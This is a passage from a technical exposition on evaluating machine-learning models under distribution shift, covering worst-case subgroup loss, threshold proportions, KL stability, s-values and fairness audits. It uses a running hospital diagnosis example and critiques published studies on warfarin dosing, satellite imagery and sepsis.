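Using the standard of care's average as the limit for every subgroup is harsh. The new model makes fewer mistakes than the doctors in all four cells, yet its threshold against the doctors' average is 59%. Rural patients are harder to diagnose in this example, so the doctors would not meet their own average in a rural clinic either.

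The evaluator can allow for this by changing the loss to the model's error minus the doctors' error on the same patient, with a limit of zero. The new model then passes for every subgroup, because the difference is negative in every cell. This comparison suits a hospital that has to choose between the model and its doctors. However, a model can pass with a high error rate if the doctors' rate is higher. The new model passes even though it misdiagnoses older country patients half the time, because the doctors misdiagnosed them 56% of the time. A hospital could guard against that by also setting a fixed limit on the model's own error.

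Using an existing model's average score as the acceptable loss has the same weakness as using the doctors' average. The old and new models have the same overall error rate, so the new model meets this standard only for the population as a whole. Comparing the two models patient by patient is more informative, because it shows that the new model is 10 points worse for older country patients and one point better for younger city patients.

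A non-inferiority margin is how much worse a new method may be than the old one and still count as no worse for practical purposes. With a margin of 2 points, the new model passes for subgroups of 25% or more, and with a margin of 5 points, for subgroups of 10% or more. The margin needs its own justification, such as a benefit elsewhere that makes up for the extra errors. Losses within the margin can also accumulate over successive updates. If each of ten updates is 2 points worse than the version before, every update passes a 2-point margin, but the tenth is 20 points worse than the original. Petrick and colleagues describe research on procedures for updating a medical model that keep each revision non-inferior to the original. Comparing every revision with the same fixed model prevents this accumulation.

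### Who falls below the cut-off

Li and colleagues present worst-case evaluation as an application of the political philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, with loss as what is distributed. Rawls's difference principle favors the arrangement that most benefits the worst-off group. This is a reason to look at the worst subgroup instead of the average, but the principle does not specify a group size, so it gives no reason to choose a minimum proportion of 5% or 20%.

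An evaluator also cannot avoid choosing a minimum by protecting groups of any size, because every imperfect model would fail such a test if Z were detailed enough. The evaluation therefore needs a cut-off or a set of weights, and people in groups below the cut-off get a weaker guarantee for a reason unrelated to their needs.

How much weaker can be worked out when losses are never negative. Take a group with a share s of the population, smaller than α, and an average loss L. Add other patients until the combined group has a share α. Even if the model makes no mistakes on the added patients, the combined group's average loss is s × L / α, and the certificate limits this to ℓ̄. So

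L ≤ ℓ̄ × α / s.

With the hospital's limit of 0.25 and threshold of 22.9%, a group with 15% of the patients has an error rate of at most 0.38, and a group with 10% has at most 0.57. For a group below 5.7%, such as the older country patients at 5%, the formula gives a bound above 1, which doesn't limit the error rate.

When data are thin, it is fair to defend the cut-off as a limit on what the evaluator claims to know, not a ranking of people's importance. That argument is less persuasive when more data would be easy to collect, or when the same people fall below the line every time. In New York's first example, the categories that an auditor may leave out are all Native American or Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander. A percentage also doesn't show how many people are involved. A 5% cut-off affects groups of up to 500 people at a hospital with 10,000 patients, and groups of up to 5 million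 at a service with 100 million users.

The cut-off can exclude a group that shrinks because the model serves it badly. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated users who leave a service that works badly for them. If such a group falls from 6% of users to 4%, a certificate with an α of 5% no longer has to cover it, and the model may look better because those users left.

An evaluator can reduce these effects by collecting extra data on specific small groups, testing each group separately, and reporting the results alongside the certificate. New York's requirement to publish the numbers for excluded categories is a limited version of this.

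### A share of the data and a share of the people

All the calculations above treat a share of the evaluation data as a share of the people affected, but the two can differ widely. Suppose a hospital tests a model on scans from 1,000 patients. The 800 city patients have three scans each and the 200 country patients have one each. Country patients are 20% of the people but only 7.7% of the scans (200 of 2,600), so a certificate for subgroups with at least 10% of the scans need not cover them.

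The hospital can fix this by weighting each scan by one divided by the number of scans from that patient. Country patients then make up 20% of the total weight. The evaluator also has to keep each patient's scans in the same fold, because several images from one patient are not independent, as Petrick and colleagues stress.

Test sets can also differ from the population on purpose. Petrick and colleagues explain that developers often include extra patients with a rare disease, because a representative sample would contain too few. Suppose 1% of the population is sick but half the test set is. One group contains 10% of the sick patients and 1% of the healthy ones, and another contains 1% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Each group makes up 5.5% of the test set, but the first makes up about 1.1% of the population and the second about 9.9%.

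Reweighting can restore the right proportions here too, but each healthy patient would then count 99 times as much as each sick one, and the model's failures to detect the disease would barely affect the average. Running the test twice is usually clearer, once on the sick patients with missed cases as the loss and once on the healthy ones with false alarms as the loss. A minimum proportion of 5% then means 5% of sick patients in the first test and 5% of healthy patients in the second.

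Reweighting cannot add people whom the data collectors never reached. Li and colleagues report that less than 5% of the participants in more than 10,000 cancer trials funded by the US National Cancer Institute were non-white. If α were set at 5% of such data, the certificate would not cover non-white participants even as a single group. The federal hiring rule applies its 2% threshold to the labor force or the workforce, while New York's applies to the audit data, so a group that rarely applies for jobs could count under the federal rule but not under the city's. The federal approach is better for most purposes, so an evaluator should first set α as a share of the people the system ought to serve and then convert it into a share of the data.

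### Fixing both numbers in advance

Almost any model looks acceptable at some point on its robustness curve. The hospital's model fails at α = 20% with a limit of 0.25, but a developer who has seen the results can raise α to 25%, or the limit to 0.30, and report a pass. Either report would be true, but a reader who did not know about the original requirement would wrongly take it as evidence that the model had met a standard set in advance.

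Random error adds to the problem. An estimated curve is too low in some places by luck, and someone who picks the most favorable point will tend to pick one of those places. The fixed-order procedure for finding α* accounts for searching over proportions, but only if the evaluator chose the limit beforehand. It does not account for trying other limits, other choices of Z or other versions of the model. If ten versions are all slightly unacceptable and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

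Reusing one test set is harder to correct for, because developers learn from each result and adjust the model to those particular cases. Petrick and colleagues describe an FDA method that limits how much developers learn from each test. The method substantially reduced this kind of overfitting even with small test sets, but made the reported performance less certain.

The simplest protection is to write down the loss, Z, α and ℓ̄, and what will happen if the model fails, before anyone runs it on the evaluation data. A pilot study on separate data can show whether the requirement is realistic. The evaluator should still publish the whole robustness curve afterwards, because another hospital may need a different α and ℓ̄. If the results show that the original requirement was a mistake, the evaluator can change it, but should say so and test the model against the new requirement on fresh data.

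## Other ways to state how much change a model can bear

A threshold proportion measures change by the size of a subgroup. Some researchers instead measure change as a statistical distance, as corruption of the data, or as a gap weighted by group size, and a model can appear robust on one measure but not on another. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) sort evaluation methods by what data the evaluator has from the new population. An evaluator with labeled cases can test the model directly, and one with only unlabeled cases can try to predict its performance. Measures of robustness and stability are for evaluators who have no data from the new population.

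### The smallest shift that does the damage

Namkoong and colleagues keep the acceptable loss ℓ̄ but measure change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one population is from another. Take the factor by which each type of case has become more or less common, take its logarithm, and average over the new population Q:

KL(Q, P) = E_Q[ln(share of the type in Q / share of the type in P)].

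The divergence is 0 if the two populations are the same. The stability of a model, I, is the lowest KL(Q, P) over all populations Q with an average loss of at least ℓ̄, so a larger I is better. As with the worst-case subgroup loss, a dual form turns the search over populations into a search for one number:

I = the highest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of λℓ̄ − ln E[exp(λμ(Z))].

The closest bad population weights each type of case in proportion to exp(λμ(Z)). For the four-cell hospital with a limit of 0.25, the best λ is about 5.90 and the stability is 0.54. The table compares this population with the worst subgroup at the threshold proportion of 22.9%. Both have an error rate of exactly 0.25.

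| Cell | Hospital | Closest bad population by KL | Worst subgroup at α* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, city | 50% | 24.7% | 0% |
| Older, city | 30% | 18.8% | 12.8% |
| Younger, country | 15% | 19.1% | 65.4% |
| Older, country | 5% | 37.4% | 21.8% |

A limit on the KL divergence allows a small group to grow a lot if the rest of the population changes little. Older country patients become 7.5 times as common, while every other cell stays within a factor of about two of its original share. In the worst subgroup, no cell can grow by more than a factor of 4.4, but the younger city patients can disappear.

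### Converting a share into a divergence

In a subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the population, no type of case is more than 1/α times as common as in the whole population. The subgroup's KL divergence from the population is the average logarithm of these ratios across the subgroup, so it is at most ln(1/α). *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) uses the same 1/α limit to define the tail average.

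A similar argument bounds the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (factor − 1)² over the old population. This divergence is one less than the average factor over the new population, so it is at most 1/α − 1.

| Share α | Largest factor | KL at most | Chi-squared at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.61 | 4 |
| 5% | 20 | 3.00 | 19 |
| 1% | 100 | 4.61 | 99 |

Hashimoto and colleagues used distances of 16 and 361 for groups of 20% and 5%. These distances, which are the squares of 4 and 19, are safe but much larger than necessary.

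The KL limit also links the two measures of robustness. The worst subgroup at α* has an average loss of ℓ̄, so it is one of the populations that the stability search considers, and its divergence is at most ln(1/α*). The lowest divergence can't be higher than that, so I ≤ ln(1/α*), or

exp(−I) ≥ α*.

For the hospital, exp(−I) is 0.59 and α* is 0.23. An evaluator who knows only the stability can guarantee acceptable performance only in subgroups with more than 59% of the patients, although performance is acceptable in every subgroup with more than 23%.

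Let x = λ(μ(Z) − ℓ̄). Then exp(−I) is the lowest average of exp(x) over all positive λ, and the threshold proportion α* is the lowest average of (1 + x)₊. Since exp(x) is never smaller than (1 + x)₊, exp(−I) is never smaller than α*. The size of the gap depends on the distribution of the risks. If they are exponentially distributed and the limit is k times the average, exp(−I) is exactly k times α*. For example, with a limit of twice the average, exp(−I) is 74% and α* is 37%.

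The threshold proportion and the stability can each give a guarantee where the other gives none. In the clinic from the previous section, older country patients rise from 5% to 25% and younger ones from 15% to 35%. The clinic's KL divergence from the hospital is 0.42, which is below the stability of 0.54, so its error rate is guaranteed to be below 0.25. The threshold proportion gives no such guarantee, because older country patients become five times as common and it covers factors only up to 4.4. Now suppose the hospital opens a clinic for older city patients alone. They are 30% of the hospital's patients, so the threshold proportion covers them. Their divergence is 1.20, well above 0.54, so the stability gives no guarantee, even though their error rate is only 0.08.

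There is also no general way to convert a divergence back into a share. If a type of patient grows from 0.1% of the population to 10% and everyone else shrinks in proportion, the divergence is only 0.37, but covering that change with a subgroup would require an α of 1%.

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a second model has an error rate of 0.26 for a quarter of the patients and 0.05 for the rest, so its average is nearly the same as that of the hospital's model. Its threshold proportion is 26.3%, which is worse than the hospital model's 22.9%. But its stability is 1.14, more than twice the hospital model's, because almost the whole population would have to come from the worse-served quarter before the average reached 0.25. An evaluator should prefer the KL ranking when the fear is that a tiny, very badly served group might grow enormously, and the threshold proportion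 when the aim is to find out which groups in today's data are large enough to be safe.

### What the stability measure costs to estimate

The exponential weights make stability hard to estimate when costs, such as waiting times or financial losses, have no ceiling. If the limit is high, a few extreme observations can dominate the average of exp(λμ). Namkoong and colleagues prove that no method avoids this difficulty. For costs with a roughly exponential tail and a limit k times the average, the error with n records shrinks like 1/√n when k is below about 2, but only like n^(−1/k) when k is larger. At k = 4, halving the error takes 16 times as many records instead of four times as many. These rates assume that the evaluator knows how quickly the tail decays. Otherwise, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than 1/ln n, a rate so slow that more data hardly helps.

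An error rate can't exceed 1, so the hospital avoids this slowdown, but it still has to estimate the conditional risks. Namkoong and colleagues put a regression's predictions directly into the dual form, without the correction that Li and colleagues use for the worst-case loss. The earlier regression that smoothed the country patients' risks to 0.38 and 0.18 raises the estimated stability from 0.54 to 0.99, so the model appears to tolerate almost twice as large a shift as it really does.

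Namkoong and colleagues simulated a queue with three types of job and compared a simple scheduling rule with a policy that a neural network had learned in the simulator. The network had the lower average cost (1,869 against 1,904), but the simple rule was slightly more stable (0.236 against 0.225) when the cost limit was about twice the network's average. The difference in stability grew at higher limits. The simple rule also held up better in five simulated changes, such as a sudden surge in arrivals.

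Their other test used a national health survey to predict whether people on low incomes had recently visited a doctor. They let ten core variables shift, including employment and Medicaid enrollment, and set the limit at an error rate of 44%.

| Model | Error rate in 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |

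On data from later years, the boosted trees got substantially worse and the other two models did not. The boosted trees had relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health professionals, which changed over time. The stability measure therefore identified the fragile model from 2015 data alone. It was worse at finer distinctions. The random forest had a much lower stability score than logistic regression but did about as well in later years. Namkoong and colleagues concede that the measure may be too conservative for comparisons that close.

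### The shift that reverses a finding

*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) uses the same distance to determine when a statistical result would change sign. The s-value is the highest exp(−KL(Q, P)) over all populations Q in which the quantity of interest is zero. A value near 1 means a tiny shift could reverse the finding, and a value of 0 means no reweighting of the population could. If the quantity is the model's average loss minus ℓ̄, and only the distribution of Z can shift, the s-value equals exp(−I), which is 0.59 for the hospital.

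The s-value also applies to quantities that aren't simple averages, such as the slope of a regression line. Gupta and Rothenhäusler demonstrate it on Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with nearly the same fitted line. The slope is 0.5 and the p-value 0.002 in all four, but the s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. In the second dataset the points follow a curve, so changing only the input distribution could flatten the line, which could not happen in the first.

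The last dataset shows a serious limitation of the s-value. Ten of the eleven points have the same input value, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. Most statisticians would call that slope worthless, yet its s-value is 0, which indicates perfect stability. Reweighting can change how much the eleventh point counts but not where it lies, and the line slopes upward whatever weight the point has.

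For slopes, the search over populations can also get stuck at a local optimum. Gupta and Rothenhäusler offer a simpler way to calculate a lower bound on the s-value. A high bound shows that a finding is unstable, but a low one doesn't show that it is stable.

The variable-by-variable version may be the most useful part of the method. In a randomized trial of an American job program with 722 participants, the estimated effect on annual earnings was $820. A shift in the distribution of age, education or previous earnings could reverse the sign of this estimate, but a shift in marital status could not. Someone planning the same program in another city would therefore know to check the average age, education and earnings of job seekers there. To test this, Gupta and Rothenhäusler split the trial into two parts with very different estimated effects. Reweighting one part to match the other's averages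 on those three variables brought the two estimates closer together.

### When the records themselves may change

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, let each record's inputs change as well as its weight, while the true labels stay fixed. Inputs might change because a clerk enters a wrong value, or because applicants for a benefit adjust their answers to qualify. The evaluator sets a limit on the average loss, and the method finds the smallest total change to the data that reaches it. The change to each record is measured as θ₁ times the squared distance its inputs move, plus θ₂ times a penalty on its change in weight, such as the one behind the KL divergence.

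If θ₁ is infinite, no record can move and the method reduces to KL stability. If θ₂ is infinite, every record keeps its weight and only corruption remains. For the hospital, raising the error rate from 0.099 to 0.25 by corruption alone would mean moving another 15.1% of patients across the line between one diagnosis and the other. Patients already close to that line need the smallest changes to cross it. A model can have excellent subgroup results and still be vulnerable if many of its correct predictions are close to the line.

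Blanchet and colleagues used California census data to compare three versions of a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. One was trained in the ordinary way, one against altered inputs, and one with extra weight on high-loss cases. Both special methods improved stability. The network trained against altered inputs did best when the penalty for moving records was small, and the one trained with extra weight on high-loss cases did best when the penalty for reweighting records was small. The ranking therefore depends on θ₁ and θ₂, and the data do not determine how to set them. An evaluator could reasonably report the two extremes separately instead of choosing a mixture.

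The method can also allow only one input to change at a time. In the income test, the network was unusually sensitive to the variable recording whether someone was American Indian. The researchers then checked accuracy by race and found 72% for the worst-served group, compared with 82% overall. Training the network against changes in that variable alone raised the worst group's accuracy more than any other method they tried. Comparing sensitivity across inputs requires some care because squared distance depends on the units. Switching a yes-or-no variable coded as 0 or 1 counts the same as changing age by one year.

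### Guarantees for groups of limited size

Kearns and colleagues handle small groups without setting a minimum proportion. They multiply the gap between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and limit the product. For the hospital's error rates, the product is 0.05 × 0.401 = 0.020 for older country patients and 0.20 × 0.176 = 0.035 for all country patients, the highest for any group the attributes can define.

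This limits the error rate of a group with share s to 0.099 + 0.035/s. The limit is 0.33 for a group with 15% of the patients and 0.80 for one with 5%, so the guarantee weakens gradually as groups shrink instead of stopping at a minimum size. The product of 0.035 is also the average excess over a cutoff of 0.099 in the direct formula for α*. Dividing it by 0.25 − 0.099 gives 23.3%, close to the true threshold of 22.9%. An audit of this kind therefore gives a good upper limit on the threshold proportion, as long as it covered every group that Z can define. However, the weighting makes severe harm to a few people look minor. The 40-point gap for older country patients scores lower than the 4-point advantage of city patients, whose product is 0.035.

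Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, address errors in the audit itself. The evaluator chooses a tolerance and a collection of groups, which may be infinite. Their method repeatedly resamples the data to find confidence limits that hold for all the groups at once. It can then certify groups whose limits are within the tolerance, and it can flag groups that the model serves badly while controlling the expected proportion of false alarms among those flagged. Unlike a threshold proportion, flagging identifies the specific groups affected. But the audit gives no guarantee for groups outside the collection, and the limits for small groups will often be too wide to certify or flag them.

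A result about conformal prediction shows how much any of these methods can guarantee without assumptions. Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a range that contains the truth with a stated probability, say 90%. That probability is an average over everyone, so the range could miss far more often in one group. In *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) tried to guarantee 90% for every group above a given share of the population. An easy way to guarantee this for all groups of at least 5% is to require 99.5% overall, because even if the 0.5% of cases that the range misses all fall in one group of 5%, that group's miss rate is 10%.

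The resulting ranges can be very wide. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can make them substantially narrower than their simple one does if the inputs are continuous, any set of inputs can count as a group, and no assumptions are made about how the data arose. Their simple method uses the same arithmetic as the quick bound on α*, the average loss divided by the acceptable loss. Both face the same obstacle. When no two patients share the same inputs, no finite dataset is enough to distinguish a 10% risk of error for every patient from certain error for a tenth of them, picked out by an intricate pattern in the inputs. A threshold proportion below the quick bound therefore rests on an assumption, usually that a regression can find the pattern in the losses. Barber and colleagues could get narrower ranges when they restricted the groups to simple shapes, which is a good argument for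 keeping Z short.

### Treatment effects and a second population

Jeong and Namkoong apply the worst-subgroup idea to treatment effects. They fix the minimum proportion and report the worst average effect, but an evaluator can instead find the proportion at which that effect reaches zero. Suppose a drug shortens hospital stays by three days for 60% of patients and by one day for 25%, but lengthens them by two days for the remaining 15%. The average benefit is 1.75 days. Among the worst-affected 40%, stays are slightly longer on average, and the average benefit reaches zero at 41.7%. The drug therefore shortens stays on average in any subgroup larger than that.

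Effects are harder to work with than losses because nobody observes them directly. Each patient either took the drug or didn't, so researchers can only estimate average effects for patients with similar records. Kallus proved that the average change among the people a policy hurts most is at least as bad as the worst tail average computed from those group averages, and *Welfare at Risk* (Lambros and Melo, 2026) builds on this inequality. If half the patients with identical records gain four days and the other half lose two, the group average is a gain of one day, which hides the losses.

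Lambros and Melo also show that the average loss among the worst-off can grow if the population changes after the calculation. In their simulation of a policy in eight markets, the worst-off quarter of people had an average welfare change of −0.091. After they moved half the people in the two best-off markets to the two worst-off ones, the worst-off quarter of the new population had an average change of −0.206, more than twice the loss. More data from the original population would not have helped, because the calculation was correct for that population.

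The hospital could make the same mistake. At α = 25% its worst-case loss is 0.236, so it can truthfully say that every subgroup that makes up a quarter of its patients has an error rate below 0.25. But at the clinic where older country patients make up 25%, that group has an error rate of 0.50. The certificate doesn't rule this out because it covers only subgroups of the hospital's population, and older country patients make up only 5% of that population.

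If no type of case becomes more than k times as common in the new population, the evaluator can correct for this by using α = b/k on the old data, where b is the subgroup's share of the new population. This works because such a subgroup contains no type at more than k/b times its old rate. For the clinic, α is 25%/5 = 5%, and the worst-case loss of 0.50 is exactly right.

Lambros and Melo instead compute the worst tail average over all populations within a chosen chi-squared distance. In their simulation, the actual shift was 0.080 on their scale, but allowing for 0.028 was enough to avoid overstating welfare. When they had to estimate the original population from a sample, a 95% success rate required allowing for about 0.06 with 600 people and 0.20 with 40. The method works only if the analyst can guess the size of the shift, which the stability measures are meant to make unnecessary.

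### Whether a limit on cost is easier to set

The methods differ in what the evaluator has to decide beforehand and what has to be interpreted afterwards.

| Measure | Set beforehand | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold proportion | Acceptable loss | Share of the data |
| KL stability | Acceptable loss | Divergence |
| s-value | A change of sign | exp(−divergence), from 0 to 1 |
| Stability with corruption | Acceptable loss, two prices | Total cost |
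| Size-weighted audit | Largest permitted product | Whether any group exceeds it |
| Worst-case treatment effect | Minimum proportion | Effect |

A hospital that follows Namkoong and colleagues and first sets a limit on the model's loss still needs a cut-off for judging whether a stability of 0.54 is good, just as it needed one to judge a threshold of 22.9%. Gupta and Rothenhäusler say the cut-off should depend on the shifts people expect, but they still recommend treating an s-value above 0.6 as a warning. The hospital's model passes with an s-value of 0.59 but would fail with 0.62 if the hospital tightened its limit from 0.25 to 0.24, and there is nothing special about 0.6 that justifies treating the two cases differently.

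Hait (2026), in *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability*, argues that a distance to failure has no universal minimum and is useful only if people can interpret its units. Hait also warns against reading it as a probability. That mistake is especially easy to make with an s-value, which runs from 0 to 1 like a p-value but doesn't measure how likely the damaging shift is.

Converting divergence into standard deviations makes it a little easier to interpret. In *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022) give a formula for a bell-shaped population: a divergence of D can move the average by up to √(2D) standard deviations, so a stability of 0.54 corresponds to a shift of about one standard deviation. They also suggest measuring the divergence between real datasets, such as surveys from different countries, as a basis for comparison. A hospital could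 do this with its own past records or with other hospitals' records. A stability of 0.54 would be a comfortable margin if its patient mix typically moves by 0.05 a year, but not if two of its sites already differ by 0.8.

Setting only a loss limit works best for choosing between models. The evaluator can rank them without interpreting the units and can check whether the ranking holds at several limits, as Namkoong and colleagues did in the health survey with error rates from 28% to 50%. For approving a single model, the threshold proportion is easier to interpret, because a hospital can compare 22.9% with the size of a community it serves without first building a table of divergences.

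None of these measures separates a model's mistakes from unavoidable uncertainty. Londschien raises this problem for robust training with squared error, where a group's loss is the square of its average error plus the variance of its errors. Suppose one group has an average error of 0 and a variance of 4, and another has an average error of 1.5 and a variance of 1. Their losses are 4 and 3.25, so a tail average concentrates on the first group, although the model is systematically wrong only about the second. Londschien's training method therefore applies the tail average only to the squared average errors. An evaluator who wants to know how much harm a group may suffer should keep the full loss, but a developer deciding what to fix would do better to look at the squared average error and the variance separately.

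Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann object more broadly that worst-case shifts are often too pessimistic to be informative. In their alternative, the probabilities of events differ between populations at random rather than in the most damaging way. Researchers estimate the same quantity by several methods, then widen the confidence interval according to how much the estimates disagree beyond what sampling error would explain. In one simulated example, the usual formula understated the variance of an average by a factor of about four. For a hospital, such an interval would be a reasonable forecast of the error rate at a typical new site, but it would give no guarantee for a site whose patients are those the model serves worst.

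## What the published evaluations found

Four published evaluations apply worst-case subgroup testing to real data in some detail, covering warfarin doses, satellite images, sepsis and deterioration in hospital patients. None reports a threshold proportion α* for an average loss. Li and colleagues, who define α*, plot robustness curves for warfarin and satellite images but never set an acceptable loss, so the curves have no limit to cross. The sepsis study also gives only curves. The deterioration study sets a limit and finds where the model crosses it, but the score it uses is not an average loss.

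### Models that look the same on average

Earlier work on warfarin had found that a linear model predicts doses better on average than neural networks and several other complex methods. Li and colleagues tested whether such a simple model does worse in small groups. They compared four models on 4,788 patients with complete records: linear regression, ridge regression (a linear model with its coefficients pulled towards zero), random forests and XGBoost. The last two combine many decision trees. Any of the models' inputs could define a subgroup, and the loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose. The linear model's curve stayed close to the others down to α = 5%, so its simplicity seems to add little error even in the worst-case small subgroups.

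All four models did badly at α = 5%, however, with losses as much as six times the average. At six times the average, the worst 5% of patients account for 30% of the total squared error, and a typical error among them is about 2.4 (√6) times as large as in the whole population. An evaluator who accepted that loss would get an α* of about 5%, while the quick bound from the average alone would give 16.7%. A stricter limit would give a larger α*. Li and colleagues describe their result as certifying the linear model, but it does so only relative to the other three, and a doctor could not tell from the curves whether any of the four is safe to use.

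The four curves could also be similar for reasons other than equal robustness. Each curve depends on a regression that predicts the model's loss, and if the regression smooths over the same small groups every time, the curves understate real differences between the models. The worst 5% contains at most 239 patients, which is not many for a regression that uses every demographic, genetic and medical variable. The error bars show variation over 50 random runs on the same patients, so they do not measure how much the result would change with new patients. No one checked the ranking on patients from a later period or another hospital.

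### Whether the curve predicts later results

The satellite study, which covers 62 categories of land use, does include a check on later images. Li and colleagues computed the curves on 11,483 held-out images taken up to 2013, then compared the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Three of the models were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and then trained on satellite images. Two of these use the DenseNet design. One was trained to minimize the average loss, and the other (IRM) was trained with an added penalty for features whose relationship to the answer changes between domains. The third is DPN-68.

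The fourth model came from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images paired with text. Li and colleagues averaged the weights of two versions of CLIP, giving 60% to the original and 40% to one trained further on satellite images. They chose this mixture because its accuracy on the older images was close to that of the other models. The loss in the table is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right category.

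| Model | Accuracy, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa, 2016–2018 | Loss, to 2013 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Loss, Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP mixture | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, average loss | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

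The IRM model had the lowest average loss on the older images, but the CLIP mixture did better on the robustness curves, by a margin that widened as α shrank. This was true when subgroups could depend on location, region, year and cloud cover, and also when the true category was added. The CLIP mixture then did best on the later images, both overall and in Africa.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with two weaker ImageNet models, each paired with a new CLIP mixture of similar accuracy. They reported the worst-case loss for these pairs at α = 10%.

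| Model | Accuracy, to 2013 | Loss, to 2013 | W_10% | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Loss, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP mixture, 24% further trained | 0.47 | 2.84 | 3.47 | 0.45 | 2.85 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.48 | 2.84 | 5.05 | 0.40 | 3.36 |
| CLIP mixture, 27% further trained | 0.51 | 3.07 | 3.54 | 0.48 | 3.08 |
| VGG-11 | 0.51 | 3.06 | 6.07 | 0.45 | 3.68 |

In each pair, the average losses are almost identical but the worst-case losses differ widely, and the model with the lower worst-case loss later performed better. These figures also give one point on each curve, so with an acceptable loss of 4, α* would be below 10% for both CLIP mixtures and above 10% for ResNet-18 and VGG-11.

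The two tables provide less evidence than they appear to, because all three CLIP mixtures combine the same two networks. The comparisons are therefore mostly repeats of one comparison, between CLIP and models that started from ImageNet. Li and colleagues also knew from earlier work that CLIP did well on this dataset, and they hoped their measure would reproduce that result. It did, which is encouraging, but ranking models whose robustness nobody knew beforehand would be a harder test. The first table provides little evidence on whether the curves can separate its three ImageNet models, because the later accuracies of those models were within two percentage points of each other.

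A more serious problem is that Li and colleagues rescaled CLIP's loss. The CLIP mixture in the first table originally had an average loss of about 1.6, well below the 2.4 to 2.8 of the other models. They deliberately handicapped it to make the averages match by changing its "temperature", a setting that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing its first choice. Without that change, CLIP would have had the best average loss, and a robustness curve would not have been needed to choose it.

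Rescaling can also flatten the curve. A model that gave all 62 categories the same probability would have a loss of ln 62, or about 4.13, on every image. It would be useless, yet its W_10% of 4.13 would be better than those of ResNet-18 and VGG-11, and with an acceptable loss of 4.2 its α* would be 0. Making CLIP's probabilities less extreme makes it somewhat more like this model. This seems to have happened, since its loss rose only from 2.78 to 2.84 on the later images while its accuracy fell by five percentage points. The ImageNet models had the opposite problem. Li and colleagues found that the ordinary DenseNet had more extreme losses, which they attribute to overconfidence when it is wrong. A developer could reduce that by changing its temperature too. A fairer comparison would set each model's temperature to minimize its average loss before computing the curves.

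CLIP's lead in accuracy on the later images is real, because temperature does not affect accuracy. Li and colleagues could have avoided the problem by counting right and wrong answers in the curves as well, but they left a thorough study of that loss to future work.

The formal guarantee also doesn't cover the later images. Year was one of the subgroup attributes, and the older data contains no images from 2016 to 2018, so no positive α allows for them. The mix of images changed as well, with many more residential buildings in the later African data. The study therefore shows that the curves were associated with later performance in this case, which is useful but weaker than a bound. The curves were much too pessimistic as forecasts of the average loss. ResNet-18's W_10% was 2.21 above its average loss, but its loss on the later images rose by only 0.52. Some pessimism is normal for a worst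 case, so such a curve is better suited to ranking models than to predicting their loss.

### A second hospital

Subbaswamy and colleagues came closer to checking a number in their 2021 study of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their data covered 278,947 emergency department visits to one hospital, and 2.1% of the patients had sepsis. They evaluated a diagnostic model on 10,000 held-out patients, keeping demographics and disease status fixed and letting only clinicians' ordering of a laboratory test change.

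Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the first hospital and 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues plotted the model's accuracy in the worst subgroup of each size and the share of that subgroup who had the test. The share reached 23% in the worst 39% of patients. When they ran the model at the second hospital, its accuracy was lower than at the first, roughly equal to the estimate for the 39% subgroup and well within the 95% confidence interval.

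The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the subgroup size was chosen using the second hospital's ordering rate. A reviewer with data from only the first hospital would have had no reason to pick 39% over 20% or 60%. Thams and colleagues argue more generally that it is often hard to choose a plausible size for this kind of subgroup. A reviewer who knew the rate would be 23% could reweight the tested and untested patients to match it and estimate the accuracy directly.

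An α larger than 39% is also defensible. If testing rose in the same proportion for every kind of patient, the 1/α rule would cover the change with an α of 11/23, or about 48%. Accuracy in the worst 48% can't be lower than in the worst 39%, so the model's accuracy at the second hospital should then have been at least as high as the estimate for the worst 39%, and probably higher. It only matched that estimate, which suggests that testing rose unevenly in a way that hurt the model, or that something else differed between the hospitals. Results from one hospital in the same health network aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

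Accuracy is also a poor measure for a rare disease. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right 97.9% of the time, and its curve would be flat because the method keeps the share of sepsis patients the same in every subgroup. The 10,000 evaluation patients include about 210 with sepsis, of whom about 82 would be in a 39% subgroup and 21 in a 10% subgroup. The curve therefore depends mostly on how the model classifies patients who don't have sepsis.

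Subbaswamy and colleagues also compared this model with one trained to be stable when test ordering changes. The stable model's advantage grew as the subgroups shrank and was statistically significant at subgroup sizes of 10% and below, which confirmed that the training had its intended effect. In the smaller worst-case subgroups, having the test was less closely linked to having sepsis, which implies that the ordinary model would do worse at hospitals that test almost everyone. Doubling the testing rate reduced performance only slightly, and they concluded that the model was safe under a wide range of ordering patterns.

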